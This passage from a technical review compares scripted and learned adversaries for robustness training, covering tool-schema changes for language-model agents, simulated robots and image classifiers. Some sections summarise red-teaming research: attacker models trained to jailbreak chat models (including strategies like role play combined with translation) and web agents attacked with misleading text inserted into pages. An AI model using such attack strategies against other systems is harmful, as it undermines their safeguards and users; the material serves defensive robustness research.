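Here the consistency term improved accuracy with α = 0.2 but reduced it with α = 0.5. Exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, started at 46.3%. After three rounds, it was 48.1% without the term, 53.7% with α = 0.2 and 41.7% with α = 0.5. With α = 0.2, accuracy had reached 49.5% after one round and 54.2% after two, then fell slightly in the third. On PopQA, a dataset kept out of training, it went from 34.1% to 42.1%, 37.6% and 40.2% over the three rounds, so further rounds against a stronger attacker did not steadily improve accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

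Zhu and colleagues also removed each part of the attack for one round and measured F1, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Changes used in training | F1 on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 55.7 |
| Shuffling only | 54.4 |
| False documents only | 56.7 |
| Both | 58.9 |

Shuffling alone did not help, and false documents alone raised F1 by only one point, but together they raised it by about three. This is possibly because a model trained with false documents in fixed positions can learn to discount those positions, just as a model trained on Tajdini and colleagues' narrow script learned to choose tools by their place in the list. The scripted shuffle would remove that shortcut, so the model would have to rely on the documents' content.

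## Does a learned attacker train a more robust model than a fixed one?

The main argument for a learned attacker is that as the downstream model changes during training, so do the inputs that make it fail, and only an attacker that keeps adapting can find the new ones. The main argument against is that a learned attacker may settle on one weakness, so the model is trained on fewer kinds of change than a random script would provide. Experiments support both arguments, but nearly all the experiments involve simulated robots, tables of numbers or safety training rather than format changes.

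### Attacks that go out of date

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) ran a control experiment on attacks that stop adapting. Their models predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker can shift six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by a limited amount. One training method recomputed the attacks against the current model throughout training. The other used a fixed dataset of the clean records and ten attacked copies computed in advance against an ordinary model.

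The table gives balanced accuracy (%), which is the average of the accuracies on high earners and on everyone else. Guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Attack strength in test | No attacks in training | Stored attacks | Regenerated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 76.45 | 69.56 | 74.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.1 | 73.08 | 54.98 | 73.28 |
| Logistic regression | 0.3 | 64.12 | 29.58 | 71.88 |
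| Small neural network | None | 78.27 | 78.61 | 77.53 |
| Small neural network | 0.1 | 73.77 | 34.12 | 76.61 |
| Small neural network | 0.3 | 62.75 | 4.45 | 74.20 |

At attack strength 0.1, logistic regression scored 18 points lower when trained on stored attacks than on regenerated ones. The model trained without attacks scored 73.08%, almost the same as with regenerated attacks, so nearly all of the gap comes from the stored attacks lowering accuracy. Regenerated attacks helped more clearly at strength 0.3, where they raised accuracy from 64% to 72%.

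Surprisingly, training on stored attacks was worse than training on none. One possible explanation is that stored attacks reveal the answer. To fool the ordinary model, the attacker shifts the fields one way for high earners and the other way for low earners. A model that trains on the same shifts repeatedly can learn to predict the answer from the shift, and a new attack can then exploit that rule. The damage would be easy to miss, because the neural network trained on stored attacks had the best score of the three on clean records.

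Rivas and Frank kept only averages for the stored attacks, so nobody can check how much the results varied between runs. They also left out the fairness figures for those models, which had failed a consistency check. The gaps are probably too large to be due to chance, but this is a single control experiment on one dataset.

The experiment supports adapting attacks to the current model, but this doesn't require a learned attacker, since the regenerated attacks came from a fixed procedure that follows the model's gradients. The results also don't show that a script of format changes would do similar harm, because a script that renames tools at random isn't aimed at any particular model. However, a script can become too easy. Once the downstream model succeeds on every renamed tool, renaming gives GRPO no further training signal.

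Frequent updates may also matter less for language models. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) describes a web agent trained in three rounds against learned attackers that insert misleading text into pages. Against an attacker not used in training, the agent completed 23.0% of tasks before these rounds, 29.7% after the first and 30.7% after the third. The first round produced 6.7 of the 7.7 percentage points gained. Perhaps the agent had already learned most of what it could from the later attackers, or perhaps it had reached the limit of what this training could achieve.

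### A wind from the north or the south

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the opposite risk with a robot learning to walk east. The attacker is a wind that can blow from the north or the south. If it always blows from the north, the robot learns to push north against it. When the wind stops or changes direction, the same push can make the robot unstable.

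Making the attacker random doesn't solve this, because attackers in robot control usually draw a new force from a bell curve at each moment. If the curve is narrow, the wind is nearly constant and the robot can push against it as before. If the curve is wide, gusts from the two sides cancel out over time, so the robot learns nothing about steady wind. The robot needs practice with a strong, steady wind that could come from either side. For that, the attacker would have to choose a direction at random and keep it for the whole episode, which it can't do by drawing a separate force at each moment.

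If the robot and the attacker each keep adapting to the other's last move, the robot may never learn a walk that works in either wind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot earns 1 for pushing against the wind, 0 for pushing the wrong way, and 0.7 for a careful walk that works in both winds. When the wind comes from the north, the robot learns to push north. The attacker then switches to the south, the robot learns to push south, and the attacker switches back. The robot never learns the careful walk because pushing against the current wind always earns more. If each episode instead draws the wind at random from two attackers, one for each direction, pushing either way earns 0.5 on average, so the careful walk becomes the best choice at 0.7.

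Vinitsky and colleagues cite Lloyd Shapley's 1964 work on such cycles, which showed that repeated best replies can go round in circles in a version of rock-paper-scissors. An attacker that reorders tool lists could cause the same problem by moving the correct tool each time the model learns its position, whereas a script that shuffles the list would not.

### Several attackers instead of one

Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained the robot against a population of attackers. Each attacker starts from different random weights and can add small forces to the robot's movements. The program picks one attacker at random for each episode, and later updates each attacker using only the episodes it took part in. If the robot adapts too closely to one attacker, the others can exploit this. The attackers get no reward for differing from one another, so their variety comes only from their random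 starting weights and the noise in training.

The researchers used three simulated robots and trained each method ten times, with the same total number of steps. They then tested the robots without attackers and with changed physics. The first test varied mass and friction. The second gave high friction to some body parts and low friction to others, in eight combinations. For comparison, they also trained robots with domain randomisation, which had an advantage because it used the same ranges of mass and friction as the first test. The table gives average rewards.

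| Robot and test | No attacker | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, mixed friction | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, mass and friction | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed friction | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
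| Ant, mass and friction | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant, mixed friction | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

On the first test, training against a single attacker barely changed the reward on HalfCheetah and Ant and lowered it by 7% on Hopper. On the second test, it nearly doubled the reward on Hopper, so a single attacker can sometimes help. Populations of attackers did much better on Hopper and somewhat better on HalfCheetah, but made little difference on Ant.

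Domain randomisation had the highest reward in four of the six rows, but on HalfCheetah it did about a third worse than training with no attacker. The robot had specialised in low friction and performed badly elsewhere, even though the training range covered all the conditions in the first test. Moving the friction range from 0.1–0.9 times the normal value to 0.5–1.5 times made domain randomisation the most robust method. A scripted attacker can therefore match or beat learned ones, but its success may depend on a range that the designer has to guess.

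Vinitsky and colleagues also tested each trained robot against attackers from other training runs. Robots trained against one attacker scored well against that attacker but far worse against those from any other run. Robots trained against three attackers scored well against nearly every attacker tested. The reward at the end of training against a single attacker can therefore greatly overstate a robot's robustness.

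Hopper's reward on the second test rose as the number of attackers increased to three, then tended to fall as more were added. This may be because the number of steps was fixed, so each attacker in a larger population got less training, but the experiment did not establish this.

Vinitsky and colleagues also ask whether one attacker would be enough if it had its own source of randomness. A language model that writes format changes already has that randomness. It can merge the thermostat's tools in one episode and rename them in the next, and each change lasts for the whole episode, so the limitation in the wind example doesn't apply. But training can still make the model choose the same change nearly every time.

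### Language-model attackers repeat themselves

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this tendency in safety training. In three runs, a 14-billion-parameter language model learned to write attacks on a smaller chat model. Each of twelve rounds updated the attacker twice and the chat model once, and the attacker's reward depended only on whether its attacks succeeded.

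To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 goals and used embeddings to measure how far apart the prompts for the same goal were. In two of the three runs, this spread first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times that of the untrained attacker. By the end of the three runs, it was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 times the untrained attacker's. Part of the decline occurred because the prompts got longer, and longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among prompts of similar length, the final figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72.

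The attacker's training metrics did not show this. Its success rate kept rising, and the share of its GRPO groups with mixed outcomes went from 39% to 89%. Meanwhile, one of seven strategy types grew from 14% to 63% of successful attacks across the three runs. The runs also differed at the end, with 79% of one run's successes in a single type and another's spread across four.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had seen similar repetition, but neither result shows that co-training causes it. Tava did not run a comparison with a fixed chat model, and because GRPO makes whatever already succeeds more likely, the attacker might have narrowed against a fixed model too. Tava also decided when to stop after looking at intermediate results, which makes the final figures a little less certain than they appear.

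Attackers can also discover new strategies. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) first taught an attacker twenty ways of rewriting a request, then trained it together with a chat model. During this joint training, the attacker began to combine strategies it had learned separately, such as role play and translation. They give examples but do not report how often this happened. This finding doesn't contradict Tava's result, because an attacker can discover a new combination and then use it most of the time.

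### A frozen attacker and a moving one

*MAGIC* also includes a direct comparison. In one version, the attacker stayed frozen after its initial training while the chat model trained against it. In another, the chat model trained on plain harmful requests with no attacker. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B in per cent.

| Training | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered, first test | Harmless requests answered, second test | Wins on general instructions |
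|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| No attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Co-trained attacker | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

The co-trained attacker gave the best balance between safety and usefulness, although the frozen attacker made the model more resistant to attacks. Training without an attacker gave exactly the same resistance as the frozen attacker, but left the model answering only half of the harmless requests in the first test. Much of the resistance may therefore come from refusing more often.

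This is weak evidence for using a learned attacker to train against format changes. Training on format changes already penalises refusal, so co-training may lose the main advantage it had in this experiment. The frozen attacker was also a trained language model that could respond to each request, unlike a script with a fixed list of rules.

### How strong should the changes be?

With either kind of attacker, the designer must also choose how strong the attacks are. Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah by disturbing the sensor readings of an agent that could already run. When every attack had the same strength, the agent became robust at that strength but much less so against clearly weaker or stronger attacks. When the strength varied at random between zero and a maximum, the agent became robust over a wider range of strengths.

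A third option adjusts the strength to the situation. Schott and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. In open ground, the attacker can hide nearly all the sensor information and the agent can still recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes the task impossible, and the agent learns nothing however long it trains. Their method therefore requires each attack to leave a share α of the reward that the worst attack would destroy:

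value under attack ≥ value under worst attack + α · (clean value − value under worst attack)

Here, "value" is the future reward that the best possible agent could still obtain from the current situation. Nobody knows that agent in advance, so the program uses a slowly updated copy of the current one. At each step, it does the following:

1. A neural network estimates the copy's future reward under 40 different attack strengths, from the maximum down to almost zero.
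2. The program finds the greatest strength that still satisfies the inequality.
3. It draws the actual strength at random, in such a way that most draws fall below this limit and a few exceed it.

A standard gradient method then computes how to distort the readings, so only the strength depends on the reward limit. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well, and 0.6 was best. That agent earned more reward than those trained with constant or random strength at every level of attack, and did better on clean readings too. The results come from three training runs on one robot, and Schott and colleagues have not yet tested attacks on the environment itself.

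The strict definition would not limit an attacker that changes formats, because a valid change removes no information and the best possible model could still earn the full reward. But the practical version, which uses a copy of the current model, could be useful. In the earlier example, the model succeeds 90% of the time in format A, 80% in B, 30% in C and 2% in D. If A is the original format and α = 0.3, the attacker may only use formats with a success rate of at least 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.88, or about 28%. It could use C, where 94% of GRPO groups are informative, but not D, where only 15% are. With α = 0.6, the limit would be about 55%, which would exclude C as well.

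### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published an experiment that compares training against a scripted attacker with training against a learned one, using the same language model and the same changes to prompts or tool schemas. Tajdini and colleagues compare different scripts and consistency terms. Liu, Tan and colleagues compare supervised and reinforcement learning on a fixed set of schemas.

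*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compares the fixed-template training methods that Sadrieh's thesis also covers. After training, the gap between the best and worst templates was still as high as 40–57% of performance. An attacker that searches for the worst template might reduce this gap, but training on fixed templates can also raise the worst-case score substantially. With one template per batch, Llama-3.2-1B's score on its worst template rose from 0.21 to 0.36, on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the reference answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, several methods with multiple templates lowered the worst-case score.

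The closest evidence on format comes from models that read source code. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) changed programs in eight ways that preserve their behaviour, then had a model predict each function's name. Many of the changes leave a detail open, such as a variable's new name. The researchers chose these details either at random or by following the model's gradients towards the most damaging option. The table shows how many F1 points a normally trained model lost from a starting score of 37.8.

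| Change | Random choice | Most damaging choice found |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Insert a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Wrap code in error handling | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Unroll a loop | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A script that picks parameter names at random would make renaming look nearly harmless, but a well-chosen name does ten times as much damage. Adaptation doesn't help with loop unrolling, which involves no choice of name. An adaptive attacker should therefore have the greatest advantage on changes with many possible versions, such as names and descriptions, and a smaller one on a short list of layouts. However, these results come from small recurrent networks, and current models are much less sensitive to names.

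Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attacker searches for a damaging change and learns nothing from one program to the next. Results from image classifiers suggest that such a search may be enough. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), training on random rotations and shifts helped against other random ones but not much against the worst ones. It worked better to draw ten random versions of each image and train on the one that the model handled worst. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (2019) also reports that repeatedly searching for damaging changes works better than random sampling. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020), the worst-of-ten method was preferable to an evolutionary search that needed more computation.

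Tests on the worst case favour models trained on the worst case, so these results are weaker evidence about average performance. Still, the method would be easy to copy for tool schemas. The program could draw ten schemas from a scripted list, try the model on each and train on the hardest one with which it sometimes succeeds.

### What each attacker costs

Scripts mostly require labour, because someone has to think of the changes, write the rules and test them. A learned attacker still takes work, because its changes need a validity check and it may need demonstrations. Wen and colleagues started from 8,800 rewritten requests and used a stronger model to write out the reasoning behind them. They acknowledge that their attacker depends heavily on these initial demonstrations.

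Learned attackers also need far more computation. In each of Tava's runs, the attacker wrote 36,864 prompts, and the chat model answered each one before a third model judged the result. Tava also added four measures to keep training stable and a rule for stopping runs that had broken down. In robot control, ATLA doubled the number of steps on HalfCheetah. In Vinitsky and colleagues' robot-control experiments, a population of attackers took no longer than a single one because the program could process them together, but their machines ran out of memory with eleven attackers. Language models are much larger, although several attackers could share one model and differ only in a small set of added parameters.

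A search that covers every possibility can also take a lot of computation. With eight kinds of change, there are 64 sequences of two and 512 sequences of three. If each of the thermostat tool's three arguments can take any of 5,000 names, there are far more combinations, 125 billion in all.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues reduced this computation by having a script apply the structural changes before training, leaving blanks for the names. During training, the attacker only filled in the blanks, using gradients to avoid trying every name. They also found that training on one change at a time made the model robust to longer sequences of changes, so the search did not have to cover all the combinations.

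The same division would suit tool schemas, with a script to merge or nest the tools and an adaptive attacker to name them. The names would still need rules. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had to require different names for different variables, but a tool schema needs more than that, because the most damaging new name for "lock_door" may well be "unlock_door", and a model misled by that name has not made a formatting error.

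## Does the robustness extend to format changes absent from training?

Whichever attacker supplies the changes, a model will later meet formats that it never practised on. These can lie at three distances from training. For the thermostat tool, they might look like this:

- A new instance of a trained kind of change: training gave the tool random names, and the test gives it a random name that training never used.
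- A new combination of trained kinds: training renamed the tool in some episodes and nested its arguments in others, and the test does both at once.
- A new kind: training only renamed and nested, and the test spreads the action over five calls.

Whether a format change counts as absent from training is partly a matter of judgement. Merging every tool in the house uses the same mechanism as merging only three, but a model that handles one may still fail on the other.

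### What training guarantees

Training on an average of formats does give a guarantee, but only for formats that the attacker can produce. Suppose the attacker uses format τ with probability *p*(τ), users later meet it with probability *q*(τ), and the model's failure rate in that format is *f*(τ). Then

failure rate in use = Σ q(τ) · f(τ) ≤ [ max over τ of q(τ) / p(τ) ] · Σ p(τ) · f(τ)

The last sum is the failure rate in training. If merged tools made up a tenth of the training episodes and the model failed 2% of the time overall, a customer who uses only merged tools will see failures on at most 20% of similar requests. For a format with *p*(τ) = 0, the ratio has no upper limit, so the model could fail every request in that format despite a perfect training score. The worst-case objective has the same gap, because a good worst-case score covers every change in the allowed set *T*(*x*) but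 no others.

A model trained on seven schemas can earn full reward either by learning to read a schema or by memorising a separate translation for each of the seven. Only testing it on an eighth schema can distinguish the two. Domain randomisation relies on memorising becoming harder than reading as the number of formats grows. Whether seven schemas are enough for that, or even seventy, has to be tested by experiment.

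### One schema or seven

Liu, Tan and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on tool schemas. They trained Qwen3-4B with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO on 2,000 requests from eight of their twelve simulated domains. With each method, they used either the original schema alone or a rotation of seven schemas, including the original, merged tools, transactions, reference resolution and schema discovery. For comparison, they tried two measures that need no training. One adds a sentence to the prompt explaining how to call the tools, and the other constrains the model's first output to be a valid call to a listed tool.

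The table gives the untrained model's success rate in per cent, then the change in percentage points. The training results average three runs.

| Schema | Untrained | Added sentence | Constrained first call | Supervised, one schema | Supervised, seven | GRPO, one schema | GRPO, seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | – | 0 | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| Fully merged | 36 | +28 | +29 | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
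| Merged by class, all domains shown | 66 | +1 | −2 | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Fully split | 76 | 0 | 0 | +5 | −6 | +6 | +5 |
| Split by number range | 76 | +1 | −4 | −9 | −7 | +5 | +5 |
| Nested arguments | 77 | +1 | +1 | +2 | −8 | +6 | +4 |
| Prefixed names, all domains shown | 70 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +1 | +7 | +6 |
| No descriptions | 78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +4 | +3 |
| Reordered arguments | 78 | +1 | 0 | +2 | −8 | +6 | +4 |
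| Transaction | 28 | +6 | −11 | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Reference resolution | 77 | +3 | +7 | −13 | −4 | +6 | +11 |
| Schema discovery | 7 | +45 | +2 | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

GRPO training on the original schema alone raised success by 11 points on merged tools and 6 points on schema discovery. Training on seven schemas raised it by 43 and 68 points, respectively. Both used the same requests, so general practice at using tools doesn't explain the difference.

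The effect of variety is the gain from training on seven schemas minus the gain from training on one. It is 32 points for merged tools, 32 for transactions, 62 for schema discovery and 5 for reference resolution, all of which were among the seven training schemas. For each of the other eight schemas, it is between −2 and 0. However, on six of those eight, the model already scored within a point of its score on the original schema before training, so there was little for variety to improve.

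For schema discovery, the added sentence is an instruction to fetch the argument names before the first call and use only those names. It raised success by 45 points, far more than any training on the original schema did. The constrained first call helped mainly with merged tools. It raised the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B's success with them from 7% to 74% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's by 12 points. Someone who understands the new format has to write the added sentence, whereas software can derive the constraint from any schema.

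### What supervised training takes away

Supervised fine-tuning on seven schemas fixed the model's poor performance on the hard ones, but it lowered success by 4 to 10 points on seven of the twelve, including the original schema. Results also varied widely between runs, with success on the original schema ranging from 42% to 84% across four.

The wording of the requests, a second format change absent from the supervised model's training data, probably caused part of this loss. The training requests followed short templates, while the test requests were long and conversational, with a median of 80 words. In a separate experiment, Liu, Tan and colleagues rewrote the training requests in the conversational style and kept the correct calls. With 2,000 demonstrations, average success over ten schemas in unfamiliar domains was 70% with conversational requests and 47% with templates. Doubling the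 number of templated demonstrations raised success only to 61%.

GRPO training used the same templated requests without a comparable loss. Supervised training does not always cause the loss either. On Qwen2.5-7B, which started with much lower scores, similar mixed data raised success on every schema tested, including the original, from 54% to 78%.

### Three conditions for repair

Liu, Tan and colleagues name three conditions for GRPO to repair a schema: the training data must include the schema, the environment must reject invalid calls, and training must not use a KL penalty. A KL penalty lowers the reward when the model's output probabilities move away from the starting model's. The next table gives success rates from their ablation experiments, which used an earlier mixture of six schemas. Some rows come from a single run.

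| Training | Fully merged | Transaction | Schema discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 28% | 7% |
| GRPO, six schemas, no penalty | 79% | 65% | 75% |
| GRPO, six schemas, small penalty | 80% | 54% | 25% |
| GRPO, schema discovery only, small penalty | 68% | 37% | 12% |
| GRPO, transaction only, small penalty | 57% | 74% | 49% |
| The same without rejections | 46% | 76% | 8% |
| Supervised, original only | 47% | 18% | 2% |
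| Supervised, transaction only | 75% | 57% | 35% |
| Supervised, schema discovery only | 59% | 39% | 74% |

The penalty cut success on schema discovery from 75% to 25% but had little effect on merged tools. Schema discovery requires behaviour that the untrained model almost never shows, so learning it takes a large change in the output probabilities. A model first given supervised training on the mixture reached 75% even with the penalty, presumably because its output probabilities then needed to change less.

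Rejections seem to matter for transfer but not for the repair itself. In the comparison described earlier, leaving rejections out hurt performance on schema discovery, which was absent from that run's training data, but not on the transaction protocol.

Training can sometimes improve success on a schema that is absent from the training data. Supervised training on transactions alone raised success on merged tools from 37% to 75%. Training on the original schema raised it to only 47%, so 28 of the 38 percentage points of improvement came from the transaction format.

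### Combinations and new kinds

Liu, Tan and colleagues also tested transfer at each distance. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on seven changes, this time without schema discovery, and tested it on schemas kept out of training.

| Schemas in the test | Change in success |
|---|---|
| The trained changes | +14.6 points |
| A finer version of a trained split | +11.2 points |
| New combinations of trained changes | +8.8 points |
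| New ways to split and merge tools | −2.4 points |
| Merging by class, and schema discovery | +1.2 points |

The finer split divided a number range at four points instead of one, so it was a new example of a kind of change the model had trained on. One of the combinations joined transactions with reference resolution, so the model had to look up a handle and then write it into an open transaction. The gain in success on these held-out schemas was well over half the gain on the trained changes.

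Liu, Tan and colleagues conclude that gains don't extend to new kinds of change, but the last two rows are weaker evidence for this than they look. The new ways to split and merge closely resembled changes used in training. Training had split tools by one argument and merged whole domains, while the test split tools by every possible argument and merged small groups of related functions. The untrained model already scored 76% on the full split, about the same as on the original schema. That left little to gain, so the loss of 2.4 points may reflect only a general drop in performance from supervised training.

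Schema discovery is a better test because the untrained model scores 7% on it. But the last row averages its score with the score for merging by class, on which supervised training can cause large losses, so a gain on one could offset a loss on the other. The experiment also used only supervised training, and GRPO has not been tested in the same way at all three distances.

### New tasks as well as new formats

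A repaired format must also work with tools and requests that the model hasn't seen. In the four domains left out of training, the GRPO model kept 65% of its gain on transactions and 71% on schema discovery. The supervised model kept 43% and 67%, respectively.

Real benchmarks were much harder. Liu, Tan and colleagues rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks and tested one of the GRPO models trained on seven schemas. On a scale from 0 to 1, training raised its average score by 0.03 under the format changes used in training and by 0.003 under those absent from it. The largest gain was 0.21, in a simulated retail service whose tools had been merged. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, merging the tools had reduced the untrained model's score from 0.33 to zero, and training raised it only to 0.01.

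The model was trained on the kind of change in this last result, so an unfamiliar format cannot fully explain it. In training, the model could read a rejection and try again, but here it got no error messages. The tasks were also longer and less familiar. When given a single instruction for one of the benchmarks' tools, the trained model executed it without a rejected call at least 97% of the time on average. It had learned to write the calls, but this did little to improve its performance on full tasks.

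### Habits and translations

In contrast to these results, the scripted training used by Zhou and colleagues reduced failures after runtime errors, even though it had never included such errors. One possible explanation is that a general habit, such as trying again after an error, is useful in many formats, while a rule for translating calls into one schema is useful only for that schema.

The demonstrations in the supervised run on transactions contained no rejected calls. The model can't have learned to retry from them, so retrying is not the only thing that transfers. A habit of copying tool names from the list it is given would explain the result. Untrained Qwen3-4B fails on merged tools mostly because it keeps calling the old names. The transaction schema also lacks those names, so its demonstrations teach the model to use the listed ones. Forcing the first call to use a listed name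 raised success on merged tools by 29 points without any training.

Schema discovery and transactions both require the model to take a value returned by one call and use it in the next. This similarity might explain the rise from 7% to 35% on schema discovery, though no experiment has isolated the cause.

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 examples with one fixed set of tools for finding places and doing calculations. Simple format changes did little harm afterwards, whether the model had learned from demonstrations or rewards. These changes included renaming "arguments" to "args" in the calls and returning results as a Markdown table or a raw log instead of JSON. Replacing the tool names with random codes did more damage, particularly when the model had learned from demonstrations.

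They then tried to repair the supervised model by altering 30% of its demonstrations in three ways. Some demonstrations gained unexpected feedback followed by a correction, some ended in an unrecoverable error and a refusal, and some had reworded tool names and descriptions. The tests were harder than the format changes above, and mostly changed content:

- A familiar tool keeps its name, but its description now forbids its use.
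- A tool's reply tells the model to use a different tool.
- The documentation reverses the order in which two tools must run.
- A necessary tool fails for good, and the model should say that it cannot finish.

The first three columns of results show how many points of accuracy the model lost compared with the unchanged tools, and the last shows how often it correctly refused.

| Training | Forbidden tool | Redirection | Reversed order | Refusals |
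|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2% |
| Unaltered demonstrations | 50.4 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 0.2% |
| With unexpected feedback | 30.1 | 3.2 | 27.0 | 1.7% |
| With unrecoverable errors | 38.9 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 99.2% |
| With reworded names and descriptions | 14.9 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 2.1% |
| With all three | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 99.6% |

Training on one fixed set of tools made every result worse than before training, although the accuracy losses may have grown partly because the untrained model had less accuracy to lose. Each alteration then mainly fixed the failure most similar to it. Practice with unexpected feedback almost eliminated the loss from redirection but left the model unable to refuse. Persistence evidently transfers narrowly too, since learning to find another way after an error doesn't teach a model when to stop.

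Rewording names and descriptions had a wider effect. It cut the loss caused by reversed order from 28.0 to 10.6 points, though these demonstrations never reversed the order of any tools. It also helped with the forbidden tool, where only the description changes. In both tests, the model needs to read the documentation instead of relying on what it remembers, and training on varied wording encourages this. This supports the idea that habits transfer, though the useful habit here is reading the documentation rather than retrying.

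### The same limits in image classifiers

Researchers encountered this problem in image classifiers well before anyone trained agents on tool schemas. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on photographs from 100 classes against five types of attack. Three types alter pixel values, with different limits on the total change. The fourth alters the image's JPEG encoding, and the fifth warps the image as if it were printed on rubber. Each type had six or seven strengths, for a total of 32 attacks.

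Training against strong warping generally made the classifiers more robust to strong warping but less robust to every other type of attack. Testing only on warped images would not have revealed this drawback. Robustness from training against other types of attack transferred better. Training with an L2 limit, which restricts the root of the summed squared pixel changes, gave broader protection than training with an L∞ limit, which restricts the change to each pixel separately.

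In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) counted an image as correct only if the classifier got it right under every attack tested. A classifier trained on L∞ attacks got 71.0% of images right under those attacks. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the pixel changes, were added, and to 8.7% when small rotations and shifts were added instead. Training on the worse of the two attacks for each image raised these figures to 61.1% and 65.7%, respectively.

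They also proved that some trade-offs between attacks are unavoidable in a simple setting. In this setting, a classifier must guess a label *y*, either +1 or −1, from one strong feature that usually equals *y* and 10,000 weak features that each equal 0.02 · *y* plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 · *y* and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time.

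An L∞ attacker who may shift every feature by 0.04 can reverse the mean of the sum but not the strong feature, so a classifier that relies on the sum fails against this attack. An L1 attacker who may change the features by a total of 2 can move the sum by only 2, but can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that relies on the strong feature fails. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks.

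Valid format changes don't force this choice. The image attacker corrupts a feature without showing which one, whereas a model can detect that a tool's name has become an opaque code and use the description instead. A small model may still lack the capacity to learn every format, but the proof is no reason to think that robustness to renaming must reduce robustness to nesting.

The models were also less robust to combinations of changes. The classifier trained on L∞ attacks and rotations, but not on the two together, had 65.7% accuracy when an attacker could choose either one and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them, each at partial strength. Training improved results less on the new combinations of tool schemas than on the trained changes, so it seems sensible to include some combinations in training.

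### What widens the coverage

Training on more kinds of change is the surest way to protect against more of them, but some kinds protect more widely than others even when used alone. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on one type of attack each and tested them on four, using ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

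| Training | No attack | L2 | L∞ | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attacks | 90.22 | 83.95 | 7.67 | 10.65 | 49.22 | 3.16 |
| L2 attacks and penalty | 89.76 | 84.41 | 25.22 | 28.23 | 54.70 | 18.01 |
| L∞ attacks | 82.52 | 78.39 | 56.94 | 61.32 | 71.62 | 50.32 |
| L∞ attacks and penalty | 81.52 | 72.69 | 59.62 | 60.51 | 73.50 | 52.92 |

A classifier trained on L2 attacks got 83.95% right under that kind of attack but only 3.16% on the union of the four. Training on L∞ attacks instead raised the union figure to 50.32% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points. This appears to contradict Kang and colleagues, who found L2 training slightly better. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues used stronger L2 attacks, with a limit about nine times as large for a comparable L∞ limit. Weak attacks in training may therefore explain much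 of the low union score.

The penalty in the table is a form of regularisation, an extra training term that discourages certain solutions. It measures how far the trained attack can move the classifier's output scores *h*(*x*) from their values on the clean image, and adds λ times that distance to the loss. The reason for it is a bound on the difference between the expected losses *L*₁ and *L*₂ under two attacks:

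L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · average over x of [ d₁(x) + d₂(x) ] + D

Here *d*₁(*x*) and *d*₂(*x*) are the largest distances that each attack can move the output scores, *M* limits how fast the loss changes with those scores, and *D* accounts for using a finite sample of images. Both attacks start from the same scores, so their results can't be further apart than *d*₁(*x*) + *d*₂(*x*), and their losses can't differ by more than *M* times that sum.

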